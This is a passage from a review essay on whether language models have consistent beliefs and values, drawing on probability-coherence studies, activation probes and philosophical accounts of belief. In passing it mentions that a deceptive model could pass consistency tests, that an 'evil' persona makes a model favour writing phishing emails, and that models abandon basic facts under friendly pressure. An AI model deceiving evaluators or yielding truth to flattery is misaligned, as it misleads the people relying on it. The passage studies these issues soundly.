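In a harder test, the researchers estimated the formula from two of the three versions of the rules and predicted answers under the third. They also estimated it from two subjects, such as kidney disease and Werewolf, and predicted decisions in the third. Predictions stayed accurate for the most capable models but got considerably worse for the weaker ones. The test matters because a flexible enough formula could fit each prompt separately even if the model had nothing like a belief.

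High concordance does not rule out inconsistency. Like reliability, concordance is higher when the cases differ more, and it is unaffected by anything that raises or lowers all the answers to a prompt.

All 16 prompts also stated the facts of each case in the same words. If rewording the patient profile changed *z*, the new answers could be just as consistent with each other as the old ones. The study therefore shows that a model's answers to different questions about one description are consistent with each other, but it doesn't test whether those answers would stay the same if the same patient were described in different words.

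### Framing effects

Smolin and Wilder compared each model's estimated threshold with the one in its instructions. Weaker models often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to make the same decision under another version of the rule. These framing effects were largely absent in the strongest models. Of the three models whose thresholds the paper plots, GPT-5.6 Terra followed its instructions most closely.

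A weaker model can still have a degree of belief in this sense. If its answers to all three versions rise and fall with the same *z* but its thresholds are wrong, it ranks the cases consistently and misapplies the rule. An auditor who saw only that the model stated a probability of 40 percent and refused the 2:1 bet might wrongly conclude that it had no such degree of belief.

Position bias may have affected the thresholds, because the option to act was always "A". A bias towards the first option would make a model look too willing to act in all three versions, so it would not by itself explain why bets were different.

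### How much one stated probability captures

Sixteen prompts per case are expensive, so Smolin and Wilder checked how well a single stated probability would do. They compared predictions based on that answer alone with predictions based on all the answers except the one they were predicting:

share captured = (concordance from one probability − 0.5) / (concordance from all other answers − 0.5)

For the best models, the share was over 90 percent. For example, if all the other answers gave a concordance of 0.90 and the single probability gave 0.87, subtracting the 0.50 expected by chance from each would give a share of 0.37 / 0.40, or 92.5 percent. For weak models, a stated probability summarized the underlying belief much less well, and that belief was also less closely tied to their decisions.

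The stated probability still varies between runs, partly because the model reasons differently each time. To measure this, the researchers had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per subject, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half the variation in the stated probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

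An auditor should therefore have the model reason again before each answer, rather than sample several answers from the same reasoning. If the reasoning accounts for half the variance, averaging five answers that follow the same reasoning leaves 60 percent of the variance (0.5 + 0.5/5), while averaging five that each follow new reasoning leaves 20 percent. A person who answers from whichever considerations come to mind would vary in a similar way.

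### Binary facts, not values

All three subjects involve a single decision based on a fact that is either true or false. The method has not shown that one number explains a model's behaviour over a long task, or its views on a value question such as assisted dying. A value question has no hidden fact whose probability the model could estimate, so explaining the model's answers would require a different latent variable, such as strength of support.

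The study involves values only when the prompt gives no rule and a model has to decide for itself how likely disease must be before it recommends screening. A model with a threshold of 10 percent acts as if missing a case were nine times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold could serve as a measure of a value, but each subject had only one such prompt, so its parallel-forms reliability is unknown.

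Smolin and Wilder also accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

### When actions reveal more than stated beliefs

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test. If a model's stated probability that a patient is ill includes all the information the model has about the patient, adding the model's diagnosis should not improve a prediction of whether the patient is ill. If it does, the stated probability left out some of that information.

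GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, GPT-5 with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout each failed the test on all four medical tasks. Adding a model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by an average of 15 percent for Llama and 5 to 6 percent for the other three.

This result is weaker evidence against a single belief than it may seem. The model gave its probability and its decision in separate sessions, so it formed its judgment afresh each time. If both answers are noisy measurements of one degree of belief, the decision will contain some information that the stated probability missed. When Smolin and Wilder inferred the belief from all 16 answers, they found that decisions added little information about the truth in the most capable models.

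Yamin and colleagues also tested whether decisions shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. The decisions clearly did so in 9 of the 16 combinations, and clearly failed to only for Llama on one task. Passing both tests would not prove that a model was reporting its belief, because a sophisticated enough deceptive model could pass them too.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found larger mismatches. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, they report that models update their beliefs incoherently and act in ways that don't match those beliefs.

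### Do the probabilities add up?

Degrees of belief should also obey the rules of probability. Suppose a model puts the chance that a film will be a hit at 60 percent and the chance that it won't at 50 percent. A bookmaker could sell the model a bet on each outcome, for $0.60 and $0.50, with each bet paying $1 if it wins. The model would pay $1.10 and get back $1 whether or not the film was a hit. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models' probabilities often broke the rules, and in much the same ways as people's.

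Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested three rules on questions about future events:

- the same event should get the same probability however the question describes it
- the probabilities of all possible outcomes should add up to one
- a broad event should be at least as likely as a narrower one that it includes

When the models answered each question in a separate conversation, they broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When related questions came in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10 percent of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30.

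Neither figure is easy to interpret. Within a single conversation, the model may be fitting its later answers to its earlier ones, as on personality questionnaires. Across conversations, even a difference of one percentage point is enough for a Dutch book, so frequent violations may be small. A model could constantly violate the rules of probability and still have a *z* that predicts its decisions well.

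Yamin and colleagues confirmed that a model can do better on one of the two kinds of coherence without doing better on the other. Suppose 60 percent of patients like this one exercise, and a model gives a 10 percent chance of disease to those who exercise and 30 percent to those who don't. Its overall probability should be 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.30, or 18 percent. The models' answers typically broke this rule by much more than a standard statistical predictor's did, and the models whose probabilities best matched their actions did not necessarily follow the rule most closely.

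Coherent updating doesn't always produce better decisions either. Bayes' rule specifies how far new evidence should change a probability. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of having a model update on evidence. Some came close to Bayes' rule. Others seemed to follow a learned shortcut, and these often did better on practical tasks. They conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong in places. Even when a model applies Bayes' rule correctly, those errors carry into the result.

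### Reading beliefs from inside the model

Since stated probabilities are an imperfect guide, some researchers look at a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They train a small classifier, called a probe, on the activations for many true and false statements so that it learns to tell true from false. The probe can then classify new statements without the model answering anything, so a habit of saying "no" or picking "A" can't distort the result.

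The wording of a statement can still affect a probe's output. Researchers usually score probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a study of models trained to give wrong answers, a probe for honesty scored at least 0.9997 on questions like those it was trained on. On paraphrases it scored between 0.52 and 0.59, where random guessing would score 0.5.

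The probe there could be at fault, because it may have learned features of the original wording. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) allowed for this by training new probes on the altered statements. They added typing errors, changed the word order to sound like Yoda in *Star Wars*, and translated statements into French and Spanish. The probes separated true statements from false ones less well as the text became less familiar to the model. This suggests that the model's own representation of truth depends on wording, though machine translation and heavy typing errors may also have obscured the meaning of some statements.

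A probe for truth also may not detect belief, because researchers label the training statements by whether they are true, not by whether the model believes them. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that such probes may instead track how coherent or likely a statement is. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that probes with only two categories, true and false, partly rely on accidental features of the data. Probes with a third category, for statements that are neither, performed substantially better.

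### Stability among a model's other beliefs

A model may give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also treat "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. Its belief about Oslo is then more fragile. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, use a three-category probe to measure this fragility. They count a statement as a belief if the probe's most likely category for it is "true", and as suspended if that category is "neither". Together, these form the set *X* of statements that the model does not reject.

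For each belief *P* and each other claim *x* in *X*, they apply a probe to a sentence of the form "Given *x*, *P*" to estimate the probability of *P* given *x*. Then

stability of *P* = (number of claims *x* for which Pr(*P* | *x*) > *t*) / (number of claims in *X* other than *P*)

where the threshold *t* is the lowest probability of "true" among the model's beliefs on that subject. If a model does not reject 200 other claims and *P* stays above the threshold given 176 of them, the stability of *P* is 0.88.

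That was the median across twelve models for the locations of cities. The medians were 0.71 for what medicines treat and 0.74 for the meanings of words. The three medians are hard to compare because a single borderline belief sets the threshold for each subject. A second way of estimating the conditional probabilities gave scores closer to 1.

Most of the other claims are also irrelevant to *P*. Being told that Surat is in India should not affect anyone's belief that Paris is in France, so a fully rational believer should score close to 1 on almost everything. A score of 0.71 may be partly due to a probe that works badly on longer sentences.

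Two results suggest that the stability measure isn't just noise. After the researchers allowed for how strongly each model held a belief, different models still tended to be unusually stable or unstable on the same claims, although the median correlations were only 0.23 to 0.31. The researchers also paired beliefs that a model held equally strongly, asked the model whether each was true, and challenged its answer three times, as a disagreeing user might. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the probability of the original answer moved more for the less stable beliefs.

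A fair coin would produce 30 or more heads in 36 tosses less than once in 10,000 attempts, but the 36 results aren't independent, because models answered questions about the same statements. The effects were also small, and the 95 percent interval was entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36 combinations. The measure counts any change in the probability, including a change towards greater confidence.

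### Unfamiliar claims

An earlier framework, P-StaT (Perturbation Stability of Truth), tests how a model's beliefs respond when made-up claims count as true. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) used two kinds of claim in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. Some came from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." Others used invented names that no model should have seen, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."

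In the first test, they relabelled one kind of made-up claim as true and retrained the probe. In the second, they put 100 such claims before a question asking the model whether a real statement was true, false or neither. In both tests, they counted retractions, meaning true statements that the probe or model accepted before the change but not after it. The table gives retractions as a percentage of all true statements tested.

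| Test | Subject | Invented names | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Cities | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Probe | Medicines | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| Probe | Word meanings | 32.7 | 4.1 |
| Prompt | Cities | 36.3 | 26.1 |
| Prompt | Medicines | 27.1 | 24.6 |
| Prompt | Word meanings | 21.4 | 18.4 |

Unfamiliar claims caused more retractions in every row. The percentages understate the effect on beliefs because they include true statements that the model had not initially accepted. After the invented claims in the prompt test, models retracted 59 percent of the statements about cities that they had accepted at the start.

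The probe test is weaker evidence about the models than the word "retraction" implies, because only the labels used to train the probe change, while the model and its activations stay the same. A high retraction rate means the probe can't easily group invented claims with true ones without ceasing to classify some of the true ones as true. For cities, replacing the invented claims with random numbers caused nearly as many retractions (1.8 percent).

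The models' answers change in the prompt test, but the models initially accepted only 61 percent of the true statements about cities, compared with 94 percent for the probe. Many of these models were small, and some had not been trained as assistants. The option "true" was always labeled "a", so some retractions may reflect a change in how the models handled the letters. A hundred nonsensical claims might also make a careful reader unsure what the question meant by "true".

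### Capability and factual belief

Evidence from models' answers mostly shows that factual beliefs become more coherent as models improve. The small models that Elazar, Hase and their colleagues tested in 2021 often changed their answers to paraphrased facts, while the best models in Smolin and Wilder's study gave compatible answers to 16 different questions. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared base models from five families and found that larger and more capable models updated their probabilities more consistently with the theorem.

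Reasoning seems to be part of the explanation. Filbry and colleagues had models identify invented proteins from the results of experiments, with all the necessary probabilities in the prompt. Models updated their beliefs badly without reasoning, but recent open models came close to the exact answer with reasoning in the simpler version of the task. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results until the researchers let it run code. It then did about as well as an ideal reasoner.

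Activations don't show the same trend. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad found no consistent relationship between a model's size and the stability of its beliefs, and Haller and colleagues found that larger Llama models may depend more on familiar wording. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that beliefs inferred from activations followed Bayes' rule much better than stated beliefs did early in a game, but followed it less closely as the game went on.

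The two kinds of evidence come mostly from different models. Probes require access to a model's activations, which companies such as OpenAI don't provide for their leading models. The models in the stability study date from 2024 and early 2025. DeepSeek V3.2 would allow a direct comparison, because anyone can download it and Smolin and Wilder have already tested its answers. Researchers could infer *z* from its answers about each patient, then check whether a probe recovers the same number when they reword the patient's profile.

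## What it takes to say that a model believes or values something

An experiment can show that one number predicts sixteen answers, but whether that number is a belief depends on what a belief is. Philosophers disagree about this, and their accounts differ on what conditions a model whose answers change with the wording must meet to count as having a belief.

### What four accounts require

For the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, a belief is a pattern in how someone tends to act, think and feel, much as extraversion is. What produces the pattern doesn't matter. Some philosophers look only at behaviour, and on their view even a block of balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it always acted and reacted like someone who does. Schwitzgebel thinks full belief also involves conscious experience,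 so he uses the term "belief*" for a system that has only the right behaviour. A language model believes* a claim if:

- it consistently affirms the claim when someone asks about it directly
- it often affirms the claim when it bears on another question
- it rarely denies the claim or writes as if it didn't know
- it draws the obvious conclusions from the claim and its other beliefs*
- these tendencies are fairly stable unless new evidence against the claim appears

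Paraphrase tests check the first condition, and tests with negated statements check the third. A model could pass both tests and still fail the other conditions, for example if the claim doesn't affect its answers to other questions where it is relevant.

Schwitzgebel concluded that models did not generally meet these conditions. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes ranked waffles above eggs and sometimes the reverse. In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered that the element two places to the right of manganese was iron, and a few lines later that it was cobalt. Both models are now well out of date, and even then he thought models did very well on common knowledge, such as the capital of France.

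Interpretationists, who follow Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, ask whether beliefs and desires predict what a system does. Smolin and Wilder quote a 2025 version by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) write in *Where is the Mind?* that the beliefs and desires also have to be coherent and fairly simple. Goldstein and Lederman suggest that ChatGPT wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to pursue whatever goals the prompt sets.

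On this account, a model's answers could change with the wording, as long as its beliefs and desires predicted the changes. But random changes would make the predictions worse, and a long list of exceptions would make the interpretation less simple. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, therefore ask whether models' outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive.

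Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in a model. To find out which of two events a person thinks is more likely, a researcher can offer a dollar if one of them happens and let the person choose which. A model can't collect the dollar and may not want it. They propose looking for an internal representation of truth that meets four standards:

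- accuracy, meaning that it is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer
- coherence, meaning that it obeys logic and does not change when a sentence is only rephrased
- uniformity, meaning that it works the same way for cities, numbers and other subjects
- use, meaning that the model relies on it to produce its answers

Paraphrase tests check for coherence, which Herrmann and Levinstein argue is too weak a standard alone. A representation of "most Westerners believe this" would be just as stable across paraphrases as a representation of truth. Accuracy can only be tested on settled questions. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore exclude claims such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", and the same reasoning would exclude most questions about values. Assisted dying, for example, has no settled answer to check a model against, so the other three standards would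 have to be enough.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask in *Are Language Models Rational?* whether a model should be consistent at all. Norms of rationality don't apply to a toaster, so it can't be irrational. A base model has learned to predict text from many people who contradict each other, so contradictory answers may mean it has learned its task well. But if developers then train the model to be truthful, its internal states acquire the aim of being true. Such a model ought to be consistent, because two contradictory claims can't both be true.

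They also define how strongly a model believes a claim. Someone asks "Is it the case that ...?", and

strength of belief = probability of assent / (probability of assent + probability of dissent)

The formula leaves out replies that neither assent nor dissent. A model that assents 2 percent of the time, dissents 1 percent of the time and otherwise declines to answer gets a strength of belief of 0.67, so the score needs to be reported with the share of replies that assent or dissent.

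The definition also uses only one form of question, so any tendency to answer "no" affects it. In the moral judgments that Huang and colleagues collected, this bias averaged −0.11. A model with that bias and a balanced judgment of exactly 0.5 would say yes 39 percent of the time, whether it was asked if an act was wrong or if it was right. If "right" means "not wrong", the model's strengths of belief in the two claims add up to 0.78 instead of 1.

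Hofweber and colleagues use a result by the philosopher James Joyce to explain why this is a fault. If each belief is scored by its squared distance from the truth, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, the model's total is 0.61² + 0.39² = 0.52, whichever claim is true. Beliefs of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.50, which is closer to the truth in both cases. The argument assumes there is a truth to get close to, so it doesn't directly apply to a preference between two films.

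### How much instability a belief can survive

If a belief required the same answer to every wording, most people would have few political beliefs. Only half of the Americans in the 1980 panel gave the same answer about Russia when asked twice, six months apart. Some changes in answers also shouldn't count against a respondent, because the wording carried information. For example, a model that says it prefers one film but recommends another to a general audience has responded appropriately to two different questions.

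For the changes that remain, interpretationism suggests comparing how well a belief predicts the answers with how well a simpler description does. In Huang's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually answered no to both the "approve" and "oppose" questions, which gave it a score of −0.91. If the two questions had equal numbers of scored replies, "it answers no" would predict 95.5 percent of them. "It disapproves of these actions" would predict only about half, because it's right about one question and wrong about the other. The belief therefore doesn't help predict these replies, although it might do better with replies in the model's own words.

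This comparison requires knowing what share of the time the model gives each answer, which studies often don't report. If a model answers yes to 90 percent of the questions, opinions that fit 90 percent of its answers predict them no better than assuming it always answers yes.

Schwitzgebel thinks an attribution of belief* only has to be good enough for its purpose, and that there is no sharp cut-off. If one answer in ten goes against a model's usual view, that hardly matters to a researcher who wants to know which way the model leans over 200 questions, but it matters much more to a company about to change how it treats the model because of one reply. Schwitzgebel's earlier paper, *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, describes "in-between" cases, in which it is not quite right either to say that a person has a belief or to deny it. Many of a model's answers on contested questions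 seem to be cases of this kind.

A model can also give the same answer when a question is reworded but abandon it under pressure. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk sixteen models out of five basic claims, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that the Earth isn't flat, choosing each challenge based on the model's last reply. Some models accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after agreeing that they and the user were friends and that friends trust each other. Others gave way when the user argued that a model has no real knowledge. The eight newer models, available in February 2026, sometimes resisted for longer, but none of the five claims held up every time.

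Friendship is not evidence about which city is Spain's capital, so these reversals fail Schwitzgebel's last condition. But Sokol and colleagues were looking for any conversation that made a model give way, and the ones they print don't show how often such attempts succeed. They also counted suspending judgment as giving way. They conclude only that the five claims are not core beliefs, meaning beliefs so central that someone keeps them even when unable to answer an objection. A model might still believe, in the weaker sense in which people hold most of their beliefs, that Madrid is the capital.

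### Why a perfectly stable answer is not enough

A model that answers "neutral" to every question has a flip rate of zero, and its answers agree perfectly across wordings, formats and dates. Most studies report flip rates and raw agreement, which can't reveal that the model gives the same answer to every question. A reliability coefficient can, because its formula becomes zero divided by zero when answers don't vary between questions.

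A recited line is harder to detect. Suppose a company trains a model to say it is content whenever anyone asks about its welfare, and to answer all other questions normally. Its answers vary between questions, so even the reliability coefficient looks high. But the model would give the same reply about its welfare if it had no welfare, or if it had welfare but was not content.

To tell whether a model believes a claim or is only reciting it, a researcher needs to look at its answers to related questions. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave models sets of claims such as "Birds have wings", "A blackbird is a bird" and "Blackbirds have wings", and checked whether models that accepted the first two also accepted the third. A model that says yes to everything would score 100 percent on this test. They also measured accuracy, which would expose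 such a model if enough of the claims were false, and reversed questions would expose it too.

For values, related answers might be about particular cases. If a model answers that patients should be able to choose an assisted death, its answers about a doctor who helped a patient die should be compatible with that. If it has only learned a sentence about patient choice, its answers about the doctor may not be consistent.

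The answers should also predict what the model does. Ward and colleagues propose testing whether a model intends an outcome by guaranteeing that outcome in advance and checking whether the model changes its response. If a user reports a heart attack, GPT-4 may tell them to call an ambulance. If the user adds that an ambulance is on its way, a model that was trying to get them one should give different advice, such as to take aspirin, whereas a model that had merely learned to associate heart attacks with ambulances might repeat itself. A model that answers at random would also change its response, so the test has to be repeated over many cases.

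Earlier results show why this requirement matters. Models' stated probabilities and their descriptions of their own personalities were both reliable. The most capable models' stated probabilities predicted their decisions well, but models' personality descriptions hardly predicted how people rated their replies.

A company could train the line about contentment so thoroughly that the model drew the right conclusions from it and acted accordingly. Schwitzgebel's criterion would then count it as a belief*. Herrmann and Levinstein would still want to know whether an internal representation of the claim produced the behaviour. They suggest checking this by changing the representation. If a researcher pushes a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", and the model then recommends a newspaper for a walk in the rain, it was probably using that representation. Nobody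 has a comparable general test for values, because it's much less clear what a model should do after one of its values is altered.

### Whose belief the answers measure

All these tests assume that the answers come from one believer. With a person this is obvious, but with a model the believer could be the weights, a single conversation, or a persona. The weights are the numbers that training fixes, and every conversation uses them. A single conversation has its own history, while a persona, such as the helpful assistant, can appear in many conversations.

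In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers argues that we talk to something tied to a conversation, and that it has "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". According to Beckmann and Butlin, he rejects the model as a whole partly because its behaviour varies too much between contexts for any coherent set of beliefs to describe it. He calls his preferred candidate a thread, which continues even if the company switches models partway through the conversation.

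Beckmann and Butlin instead conclude that a conversation contains two minds in succession if a different model takes over partway through. While a model writes, it stores internal information about the earlier text, and this information can include plans. For example, when Claude wrote a line to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of the word "rabbit" was active before the line began. A different model can't read this stored information and has to build its own from the transcript, so it might choose another rhyme.

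They also argue that a persona may be a better candidate than a whole conversation for what holds beliefs and values. They cite Gilg and colleagues, who studied an internal signal for how much a model likes a task. In the default assistant, the signal is strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email, but it becomes strong for phishing when the model takes on an "evil" persona. Lampinen and colleagues found that a signal for whether a claim is true also depends on the persona. If these results hold generally, even a probe inside the model measures what the current persona believes.

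A small experiment by Beckmann and Butlin suggests that a persona lasts through a conversation by way of the information the model stores about its own earlier replies. They led Qwen 3 32B into a conversation in which it called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten. When they edited only that stored information and left the text unchanged, it called itself a "language model" ten times out of ten. They describe the result as preliminary, and it concerns one model.

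Which variation in the answers counts as error depends on what we say holds the belief. In an invented example, a researcher asks one question on a seven-point scale, using many personas, earlier conversations and wordings. The variance of the answers is 1.00, of which 0.40 comes from the persona, 0.30 from the earlier conversation, 0.20 from the wording and 0.10 from sampling.

| Believer | Real differences | Error | Typical error on the scale |
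|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | None | Persona, conversation, wording, sampling | 1.00 |
| One persona | Persona | Conversation, wording, sampling | 0.77 |
| One conversation | Persona, conversation | Wording, sampling | 0.55 |

The last column is the square root of the error variance. A belief looks steadier when it is attributed to something narrower, such as the model within a single conversation, but the result then covers fewer answers. A company can't use a finding about one conversation to predict how the model will answer its next customer.

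How to interpret reruns also depends on what counts as the believer. A researcher who runs a prompt 100 times in fresh sessions and gets 70 yeses may conclude that the model leans towards yes. But if each conversation is a separate believer, the result shows that 70 of 100 short-lived believers said yes. On the same view, a user who persuades a model that Barcelona is Spain's capital has changed the belief of one conversation without changing the model's weights.

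Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that neither extreme describes models well. The researchers predicted a model's answers about a case from its other answers about the same case. The predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when both sets of answers followed the same piece of reasoning. But they still worked reasonably well when the reasoning was different, so separate runs of one model share much of what they believe.

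Beckmann and Butlin distinguish lasting personas from shallow roles. They cite work by Sturgeon and colleagues in which playing historical roles left a model's representations of truth largely unchanged. If a simulated survey respondent, such as a voter, is only a role, its answers may be consistent without being anyone's beliefs.

### The three survey explanations, applied to models

Survey researchers have attributed changes in people's answers to the lack of an attitude, bad questions and competing considerations. All three occur in models, but not always in the same form as in people.

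A model with no attitude on a question can still give the same answer a thousand times because something in the prompt settles it, whereas a person with no attitude guesses and may guess differently next time. The sign of this is an answer that follows the position or label of an option, whatever the option says. Base models did this on census questions, and GPT-4o did it when choosing between $3,000 and a car. But GPT-4o chose sensibly when the sum changed, so it seems to have been indifferent between those two options rather than lacking preferences altogether.

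If the question causes the inconsistency, the answers should agree once a researcher clarifies the format. Newer models' replies to negative moral questions fit this pattern, since they looked unstable only when scored by their first word. Framing effects in weaker models also fit it. These models answered a bet and an equivalent rule differently, but both answers still varied with the same degree of belief.

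If a model is weighing competing considerations, its answers should depend on which reasons come up first, mainly on questions where it is torn. Verdicts that blamed everyone or no one in a quarrel flipped about half the time, far more often than verdicts against one person. This result is consistent with competing considerations but isn't decisive, because a model with no view of a quarrel would also flip often.

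Researchers can test this explanation better in models than in people, because a reasoning model writes its reasons before it answers. They can save those reasons, edit them and have the model answer again. Smolin and Wilder traced a large share of the variation to the reasoning, which fits this explanation, although their questions were about facts. Repeating their experiment with questions about assisted dying would show whether the same holds for values.

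| Explanation | What to change | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| No attitude | Swap the order or labels of the options | The answer stays with the position or label |
| Bad question | Use clearer wording, balanced opposites or full sentences | The answers come to agree |
| Competing considerations | Replace the reasoning or the text before the question | The answer follows the new reasons, mostly where reruns were already split |

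A fourth possible explanation is that the answers come from different personas, each with steady views. This explanation has no counterpart in ordinary surveys. To test it, a researcher could group the answers by persona and check whether most of the disagreement lies between the groups.

### Whether a questionnaire measures only the prompt

Sceptics argue that looking for the right explanation is a mistake, because a model's answers to a questionnaire reflect the questionnaire rather than anything the model believes. They compare the model to a library, which contains books for and against assisted dying. What a reader finds there depends on where they look, but nobody would say that the library has a view. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, take this comparison seriously, though they argue that it does not easily explain how models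 can refer to new things.

Much of the evidence in earlier sections supports the sceptics. Paraphrasing a political test changed which models differed between English and Spanish, and most of the differences between models' stated preferences about shutdown and memory loss depended on the format. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that a model in ordinary conversation has no clear line between acting and talking. We can often tell which of two contradictory statements a person believes by watching what they do, but a chatbot only produces more statements. Agents that write code or operate software offer better evidence, because their actions can contradict what they say.

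Some philosophers reply that belief doesn't require much. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that ordinary practice gives us some reason to attribute beliefs and desires to models, as long as we understand them in undemanding terms, and that consciousness calls for more caution. This answers the claim that models can't, in principle, have beliefs, but it doesn't help a researcher whose results change with the answer format.

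Ward and colleagues offer a more useful reply by treating a trait as a distribution of scores over many prompts, and calling it consistent if the scores are close together. In one experiment they repeatedly gave models 100 yes-or-no questions about gay rights and related subjects, and calculated the percentage of hostile answers each time. GPT-4 had lower percentages and a narrower spread than GPT-3.5 and GPT-3. On this view, the distribution of answers is a property of the model even though a single answer may depend on the prompt, just as a person can have a stable temperament while their mood varies from day to day.

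Comparisons between models suggest that answers depend on the model as well as the prompt. In Alhetelah and Ahmad's study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers to paraphrased prompts matched each other far more often than they matched any other model's answers.

However, a stable distribution is weaker evidence than it sounds. A model that tossed a coin for every question would average 50 percent hostile answers, and over 100 questions this figure would typically vary by only five points. The model would look fairly consistent without having any views. Random variation is also smaller when the percentage is low. At 2 percent it is about 1.4 points, so GPT-4's narrow spread is partly a result of its low score. A model's answers show that it has views only if their distribution is stable for each question and differs between questions.

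The distribution also depends on which prompts the researcher includes. If a model answers yes to 70 percent of one set of wordings, a second set from the same source should give about the same figure. When it does, "this model answers yes to about 70 percent of questions worded like these" is a fact about the model. Wordings from angry users or from lawyers might give a different figure.

Ward and colleagues also tested how a model's traits vary with the conversation so far. They call a trait stationary if it stays the same as a conversation goes on, and reflective if it mirrors how the model has already behaved in that conversation. Truthfulness and harmfulness were roughly stationary in some contexts and reflective in others. Where a trait is reflective, the sceptics are largely right, because whoever writes the earlier turns can determine the score. A researcher can check whether a trait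 is reflective by asking the same questions after a truthful conversation and after a dishonest one.
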